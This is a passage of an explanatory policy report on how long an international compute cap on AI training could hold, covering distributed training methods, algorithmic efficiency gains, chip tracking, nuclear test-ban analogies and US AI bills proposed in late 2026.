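| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. With two copies, the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training, apparently because the momentum step helps by itself. With four copies, though, the penalty was about the same at 10 billion parameters as at 2.4 billion, so it may not keep shrinking as models grow.

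These small differences in prediction error correspond to large differences in compute. Epoch AI calculates from the same experiments that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as much to compensate. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, the developer would need six times as much. Nobody has tried anything close to 10,000 copies, so the sixfold figure is only a rough guess.

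In return, the sites can use much slower links. Charles and colleagues simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model, the size of the largest Llama 3. Ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits a second between sites to keep the chips busy half the time, while DiLoCo with 100 local steps needed 2 gigabits a second.

### What one exchange contains

Developers can further reduce the data they send by compressing it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet, with 30 local steps between exchanges.

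In ordinary training, each site would send a gradient for every weight at every step, which comes to 288 gigabytes per step at 32 bits per gradient. The Covenant method divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change is rounded to 2 bits and needs another 12 bits to identify its weight. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, which is about 146 times less.

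| | Ordinary training | Covenant method |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in 30 steps | 30 | 1 |
| Data each site sends per exchange | 288 GB | 2 GB |
| Data each site sends in 30 steps | 8,640 GB | 2 GB |
| Time to send it at 1 gigabit a second | 19 hours | 16 seconds |

Each site leaves more than 98 percent of its changes out of an exchange, but it keeps a record of what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next one. Much of the information therefore arrives late instead of being lost. Sites also have to download one another's changes. In total, Lidin and colleagues measured about 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computation, so the chips were working about 94.5 percent of the time.

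### Removing the wait

DiLoCo is fragile because its sites still have to wait for each other at every exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper on one possible remedy, describes the exchanges as "bandwidth-heavy and brittle" when some sites are slow or fail.

Google's newer version mostly removes the wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights into 24 fragments. At each step, a central program collects one fragment from whichever sites are ready, averages the copies and sends the result back while the sites carry on training. Sites that have processed more text count for more in the average. A site that breaks down misses some rounds and catches up later.

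Researchers tested training across separate groups of chips by simulating the breakdowns that 1.2 million chips would suffer if each failed about once a year. With eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. The resulting models, with up to 9 billion parameters, were about as good as conventionally trained ones.

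*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over those links. In a separate comparison, models trained the new way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained ones. This is good evidence that spreading training across a handful of well-equipped sites reduces quality only slightly, although a 12-billion-parameter model is still far smaller than a frontier model.

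### The largest runs over the internet

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 over the whole run, and none needed permission to join. A program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and left out changes that looked useless or copied.

The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and two models trained in ordinary data centers. The FLOP figures come from the usual formula, and the last column gives the percentage of MMLU exam questions each model answered correctly.

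| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 14 sites | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, up to 20 sites | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| K2 | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 |
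| Llama 2 70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B did much better than the earlier internet models, one of which did no better than guessing among four answers. It also slightly beat both data-center models on MMLU, but did worse than either on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. These comparisons are weak evidence of how much splitting a run hurts performance, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and better training data since then could have made up for a substantial loss. Google's experiments are better evidence because they changed only the training method.

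Each Covenant participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are expensive data-center chips, so hobbyists with gaming computers could not take part. The requirement was this high partly because every DiLoCo site has to hold a complete copy of the model.

Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research avoided that requirement by splitting the model. They divided Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held only one. Each batch of text passed through the stages in order, and the corrections passed back through them. The researchers compressed these signals about a hundredfold so that home connections could carry them. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards, and they joined and left hundreds of times.

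The run produced a model close in quality to a comparable one trained in the ordinary way. But the network processed only 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have. The network was also very small. The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and at the same speed the network would need more than three and a half years to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in the Scher draft.

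Splitting a model this way should become somewhat easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers roughly doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within them, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining. Most of the work can be attempting problems, which separate machines can do without exchanging gradients, even if their copies of the model are a few steps out of date. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines attempting problems used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights. Much of the post-training that made DeepSeek-R1 so much better than V3 could therefore be distributed fairly easily, although a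 developer would still need a good base model.

### How far behind these runs are

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. Covenant-72B, published the following March, didn't narrow the gap, since its 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP is about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. The network that trained it was about 300 times slower than a leading data center.

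However, Epoch AI estimates that internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

To threaten a compute cap, internet runs would only have to reach the cap, not the frontier. If they grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three months, 10^25 in a year and 10^27 in about two and a half years. They could therefore reach a low cap long before they could compete with the leading companies' runs.

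Growth probably won't stay that fast, since it started from almost nothing and each further step requires far more chips. Epoch AI looked for the largest networks people have built for other purposes. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could pay for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin miners bought their machines expecting to earn money from them directly, and it isn't clear that contributors to an AI model could expect the same. Epoch AI thinks internet projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

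Epoch AI expects the leading companies to ignore training over the internet because their own data centers are more efficient. That forecast assumes no cap on the size of runs, and a ban on large runs in those data centers would change the incentives.

### Big companies and small owners

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link several of their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. Only the communities threaten a cap whose enforcement relies on big clusters.

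Large companies have a reason to split a run across sites, because it's hard to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Companies already have much of the technology for this. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of the speed it had measured in one.

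The twelve sites in Epoch AI's example would use an average of more than 800 megawatts each, so they would still be enormous data centers. A government that monitors large clusters would be watching all of them. It would have to add up their compute, but it wouldn't need to look for a new kind of facility.

If many small owners share a run, each cluster might be too small for anyone to monitor, even though the whole run is well above the cap. Epoch AI concludes that these projects limit how large a model governments can regulate if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centers. In the Pluralis design, no participant holds all the weights. That might make the model harder to steal, but it could also leave governments without a single owner they could order to stop.

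### Concentration and the chokepoint

Splitting a run doesn't reduce the computation it needs. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 64,000 H100s a full year at half their top speed, whether they are in one building or a thousand. Any loss of quality from splitting raises that number, and at Epoch AI's rough sixfold penalty the developer would need nearly 400,000. The developer still has to do the full run, which better algorithms would shrink, but no longer has to concentrate it in a few places.

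A nuclear explosion can't be split across sites, because the chain reaction has to happen in one device, almost instantly. Ten 20-kiloton explosions at ten sites don't add up to a test of a 200-kiloton warhead, because none of them shows how that warhead would behave. A country therefore couldn't get around the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 treaty by splitting a larger test into smaller ones. Training sites, by contrast, can combine their work into a model nearly as good as one trained on a single cluster.

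A training run's value as a chokepoint depends partly on its being concentrated at a few sites, where governments can block it much more easily. Barnett writes that the vast majority of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which is reassuring for now. But the absolute number of chips elsewhere matters too. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock in late 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, with about 300,000 in the largest data center. If only 2 percent of the stock were in small clusters, those clusters would together have slightly more computing power than that data center, though they would use it less efficiently.

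How much this matters depends on the size of the run. At 10^27 FLOP, the number of chips needed is a serious obstacle wherever they are. By the same arithmetic, a 10^25 FLOP run needs only about 640 H100s for a year, so a low cap depends more on keeping chips concentrated. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the Scher agreement now also limits how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, in response to this problem.

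## Working out how long a cap would hold and what must be controlled with it

Developers can combine better training methods, existing models and small clusters of chips, so a compute cap might fail sooner than any one of these alone would suggest. A useful test case is a small group that secretly breaks the rules with equipment it is legally allowed to own.

### A small cluster after three years

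Under the Scher draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored data center. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could afford a cluster at the limit. The owners would need approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, which the cluster would reach in about two weeks at half its top speed. Suppose they ignore that rule and train one model for a year.

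If each chip does half of 10^15 operations a second, the cluster does about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in the year. A group that starts three years after the cap begins can also use the better methods that have appeared since. Its run is then worth more in starting-year terms, meaning the compute that an equally good model would have needed when the cap began:

equivalent compute = chips × operations per second × seconds × (yearly gain)^(years since the cap began)

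The run is equivalent to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP if it grows tenfold each year. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, both with methods that are already out of date.

This calculation assumes that the chips run continuously all year, that the group is skilled enough to use them well, and that somebody else has discovered the better methods and let them spread. It also assumes that the methods help a small run as much as a large one, though experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. The table changes one assumption at a time.

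| Assumption changed | Equivalent compute (FLOP) | Compared with the basic case |
|---|---|---|
| None (16 chips, one year, threefold yearly gain) | 7 × 10^24 | Same |
| Yearly gain of 10 times | 2.5 × 10^26 | 37 times |
| Yearly gain of 1.5 times | 8.5 × 10^23 | One-eighth |
| Training lasts two years | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2 times |
| Chips run at 30 percent of top speed | 4 × 10^24 | 0.6 times |
| 100 such clusters share the run | 2.7 × 10^26 | 40 times |
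| Start from an open-weight model that took 4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 times |
| Start from an open-weight model that took 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 16 times |

The row for 100 clusters includes a roughly 2.5-fold loss from splitting the run, in line with Epoch AI's rough figures. The last two rows add the old model's training compute to the new run's, which is crude. DeepSeek improved its V3 base model far more than would be expected from 5 percent extra compute, so the sum may be too low for skills that a computer can check. It may be too high for other skills, because further training can't redo an old model's pretraining with better methods.

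After three years, the yearly gain matters most. Raising it from 1.5 times to 10 times makes the run worth about 300 times as much, and the difference keeps growing. The number of clusters matters second most, and the length of the run and the speed of the chips hardly matter.

Existing models matter most at the beginning of a cap, though. In its first year, the cluster could supply about 6 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. Matching a 10^26 FLOP model from scratch would take the cluster 400 years with the methods available on the first day. If efficiency triples each year, a one-year run could match that model after about five and a half years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it could do so after 2.6 years.

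A small group would also run short of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them have about 1.3 terabytes. The weights of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, and training all the weights normally takes several times as much memory as storing them. The group could therefore run such a model, but could train only a smaller one or a small part of it. Sharing a run among 100 clusters with DiLoCo wouldn't help, because every site needs a complete copy of the model.

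### A company, a state and a small group

Large companies and states would face different obstacles. The next table compares a company that obeys the Scher draft, a state that has hidden 10,000 H100s, and the small group with 16 H100s. The last two columns show how many years after the cap begins each could start a run worth 10^27 FLOP, the amount a dangerous model is assumed to need when the cap begins.

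| Developer | Compute for one run (FLOP) | Worth after three years, at 3× a year | Worth after three years, at 10× a year | Years until 10^27, at 3× | Years until 10^27, at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, one approved run at the cap | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| State, 10,000 hidden chips for a year | 1.6 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Small group, 16 chips for a year | 2.5 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 7.6 | 3.6 |

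A state with hidden chips is by far the biggest problem. Ten thousand H100s would cost roughly $310 million at the 2025 price and make up less than 0.1% of the world's stock. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips and may not want anyone to count the chips in sensitive military data centers.

The small group is only about a year behind the law-abiding company, because 16 chips can do a quarter of the cap's compute in a year. Soon after a company could legally train a dangerous model, people with unmonitored clusters could train one too, so the two limits would stop working at almost the same time.

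These dates assume that every developer can use the newest methods. Under the Scher draft, inspectors would check that approved runs use only permitted methods, perhaps from a fixed list. If the list never changed and covered data as well as algorithms, the company's run would still be worth only 10^24 FLOP after three years. The state and the small group could ignore the list, but they would have to discover new methods themselves or learn about somebody else's.

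### Tracking chips and limiting research

Chip tracking is meant to keep hidden clusters few and small. Scher and colleagues want governments to find the chips that companies and states already own and to track new ones from the factory. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They reject voluntary registration because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

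Governments could make this easier before any ban. Barnett suggests limiting exports of chipmaking equipment and selling small customers remote access to chips instead of the chips themselves, which would keep the hardware in large data centers. If nobody trusts the monitoring once a ban begins, inspectors could watch the owners switch the chips off. That would be much more expensive, because people would also lose the use of existing models.

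*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a system that combines limits built into the chips, records of where the chips go, and laws on who may make and buy them. It compares the system to a tripod because it expects the system to collapse if any of the three is missing. It would also have an expert panel lower the cap as methods improve. When a new model matched the best earlier scores on a broad set of tests with less compute, the panel would know roughly how far to lower the cap.

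But lowering the limits can't keep up for long. At a threefold yearly gain, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22 after three years to stay equally strict. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

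Some proponents of a cap also want to restrict research, because steady progress, sudden jumps in efficiency, or new kinds of AI that need far less compute could undermine it. Sudden jumps would give little warning. The transformer reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar invention would let 16 chips do the work of about 115. Barnett thinks some limits on research would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

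If the limits held the yearly gain to 1.5 times, the small group in the table would need about 20 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. But research is hard to restrict, and past attempts have had mixed results. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone created it, and the spread of weapons still depended on scarce material. US export rules also treated encryption software as a weapon, but in the 1990s programmers published it online and in books. In 1996 a federal court ruled that source code was protected speech, and by 2000 the government had lifted most export restrictions on encryption.

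Training methods resemble encryption more than bomb design, because people can send them anywhere and use them with ordinary commercial equipment. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. This seems plausible for human researchers in cooperating countries. But as Barnett points out, researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may be as reluctant to open classified research programs as to open military data centers.

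### When a ban ends

A ban may also end, and developers could then use everything they had prepared in the meantime. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. Each had only made a separate promise to stop, and there were no inspections. The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it exploded a device on September 1. More than 50 other Soviet tests followed in about two months, including the record 50,000-kiloton explosion. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

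The pause seems to have postponed many tests without preventing them. The nuclear powers carried out about 55 tests in 1957 and more than 110 in 1958, partly because they hurried to finish before the pause. In 1959 and 1960 they carried out only three, all French. They then carried out about 70 in 1961 and nearly 180 in 1962, the most in any year. The total for 1959 to 1962 was about 250, compared with about 220 for four years at the 1957 pace and more than 440 at the 1958 pace. It isn't clear which pace is the better comparison, so these figures are weak evidence of how many tests the pause prevented. They are better evidence that weapons laboratories can resume testing quickly when a ban leaves their staff and material in place.

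Some critics of pausing AI development predict a similar surge, which they call an overhang. Suppose that during a three-year cap, companies add enough chips to make their largest possible run five times bigger each year, while training methods become three times as efficient each year. The first big run after the cap could then use 125 times as much compute as the last one before it, with methods 27 times as efficient. Matching that run with the old methods would take about 3,400 times the compute of the last one. Without a cap, companies would have reached the same level in yearly steps of about 15 times, and people could have learned from each new model before the next.

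This estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. If companies added no chips for training during the cap and research limits held the yearly gain to 1.5 times, the jump would be only about 3.4 times. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, though they would still need many to serve customers. The first run after the cap might also go badly, since engineers would have had no recent practice at that scale. Governments could reduce the jump further by raising the cap in stages, for example tenfold every six months, and could evaluate the new models before each increase.

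The overhang is also less worrying if people use the time well. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the restrictions until research on controlling AI has years of demonstrated success and the world has set up a jointly monitored development project. The nuclear testing pause, by contrast, ended in 1961 when one side broke it off after negotiations had stalled. The underlying disagreement is whether researchers learn more about safety from extra time or from studying a series of gradually stronger models. The answer may depend on how dangerous the intermediate models are.

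A country could also end a cap suddenly by breaking it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place gives other countries little time to react. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models, and they are optimistic that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

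### Comparing chips with uranium

A training run is more like producing weapon material than like a nuclear test, because it requires a large industrial plant, takes months and produces the thing everyone wants. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) explains that international inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium partly because getting usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. The cases of South Africa, Sweden and the Nth Country Experiment are consistent with this.

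Drafters of AI treaties often cite test bans, but they borrow a lot from the system for controlling nuclear material. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes inspections that check whether a country is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons from the arrangements that rival states use to check each other's compliance with arms treaties. Writers on AI tend to switch freely between the two, but they usually apply the nuclear-material approach to chips.

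Still, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. A training run doesn't use them up, so the developer can train another model on them the next month. The weights correspond to the enriched uranium, but unlike uranium, they can be copied. Building twice as many bombs of the same design takes twice as much material, whereas a second copy of a model needs only another hard drive and some chips to run it on, so a single successful training run could supply the whole world.

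The difference also matters after a violation. A state can give up its weapon material under inspection, but a developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Governments have much less room for error with model weights than with uranium, since a small diverted quantity of uranium may not be enough for a bomb.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how quickly better methods reduce the inputs needed. An advanced implosion design uses less plutonium than a crude one, but a new state can't trust such a design without tests, and the saving doesn't triple every year. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had fallen by a factor of three every year since 1968, inspectors would have lost control of uranium long ago.

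The boundary between civilian and military work is also clearer for nuclear power than for AI. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. AI has no comparable step that separates harmless models from harmful ones. A model that helps chemists find drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. The nearest equivalent is the size of the training run, which is a much poorer guide to danger than uranium enrichment.

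In one way, chips are easier to control than uranium, which is mined in many countries. Only a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on equally few suppliers of memory and chipmaking machines. Barnett writes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so governments probably have time to track new production. The comparison with weapon material supports a cap combined with chip tracking, as long as governments start before anyone trains a dangerous model.

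### Other ways to control AI development

Some people who want international rules for AI do not want a cap. Daley analyzes a rule under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and accept monitoring. This would be a weaker agreement than a cap, but it could reduce the danger of surprise. It might also be easier to negotiate, at least while neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. Daley presents the rule as a test case for thinking about verification, not as a plan to adopt.

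Because declared runs would remain legal, this arrangement wouldn't build up an overhang, but it also wouldn't stop any runs. A country that learned of a rival's run could prepare for the new model, complain about it or start a run of its own. Better methods would gradually let developers build stronger models below the reporting threshold, making the warnings less useful, though perhaps they wouldn't fail suddenly, as a cap might.

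Governments could instead control the evaluation and release of models. These controls don't depend on how a developer made a model, so they can cover distilled and fine-tuned models as well as those from large runs. But they apply only after the weights exist.

Klyman and Piliero mostly emphasize norms for how states and companies behave, arguing that AI development is too widely spread among companies and countries to lock down. States have agreed to limit their conduct in similar situations. In 2015, for example, Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, although neither country could stop the other from being able to do it. Klyman and Piliero propose a similar promise about using AI in influence operations.

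The article also cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union warned each other of dangerous naval maneuvers, as a model for giving notice of large training runs. Another precedent it cites is the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. According to the article, controls on chips can limit who builds the most advanced models but will probably do little after those models spread.

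Norms don't become obsolete when training gets cheaper, but they do the least to prevent a dangerous model from existing. A promise not to misuse AI is little protection against an accident, or against a small group that never made the promise.

| Approach | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap with chip tracking and research limits (Scher and colleagues, Barnett) | Large runs, runs split across sites and new training methods | Existing models, longer inference and well-hidden chips |
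| Declared runs (Daley) | Surprise from large runs | Better methods, distillation and fine-tuning below the threshold |
| Control of evaluation and release | New models from covered developers, including distilled and fine-tuned ones | Stolen weights, models already released and developers outside the law's reach |
| Norms of conduct (Klyman and Piliero) | Agreed harmful uses of any model | Accidents, and groups that ignore the norms |

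Governments could combine these four approaches. A cap could give them more time to develop good evaluations, and if the cap fails, evaluations and norms might still limit the harm. However, none of the four does much to limit longer inference on models that people have already downloaded.

### US bills in late 2026

Members of Congress have so far focused on controlling finished models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (release carried by Targeted News Service). It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), and it relies on independent organizations to check the models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also includes evaluations and lets the government block dangerous models, but it has no binding federal safety standards.

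The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would extend control to earlier steps. In their November outline, the sponsors promised safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies' own staff could use them. This would cover much of the internal use that a release rule misses.

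Hashim and colleagues quote a more unusual provision in the draft. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, make companies set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. Training compute is one such input, so CAISI could presumably use this power to impose something like a compute cap, or to limit the chips used for experiments. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

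A company might not know it had broken a limit on capabilities until it had trained the model. CAISI could allow for this by making companies raise compute in small steps and test each model before training the next. A bigger weakness is that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, training would be about five times as efficient if efficiency tripled each year, or more than 30 times as efficient if it rose tenfold each year.

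Two other bills would intervene at different points. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). That could help with a model running on the developer's own computers but not with copies elsewhere. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The department would still have to decide which steps to restrict, because a developer would already have built a superintelligent system by the time anyone could confirm that it was one.

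None of these bills is law, and a law in one country has limited reach. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, they expected the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years.
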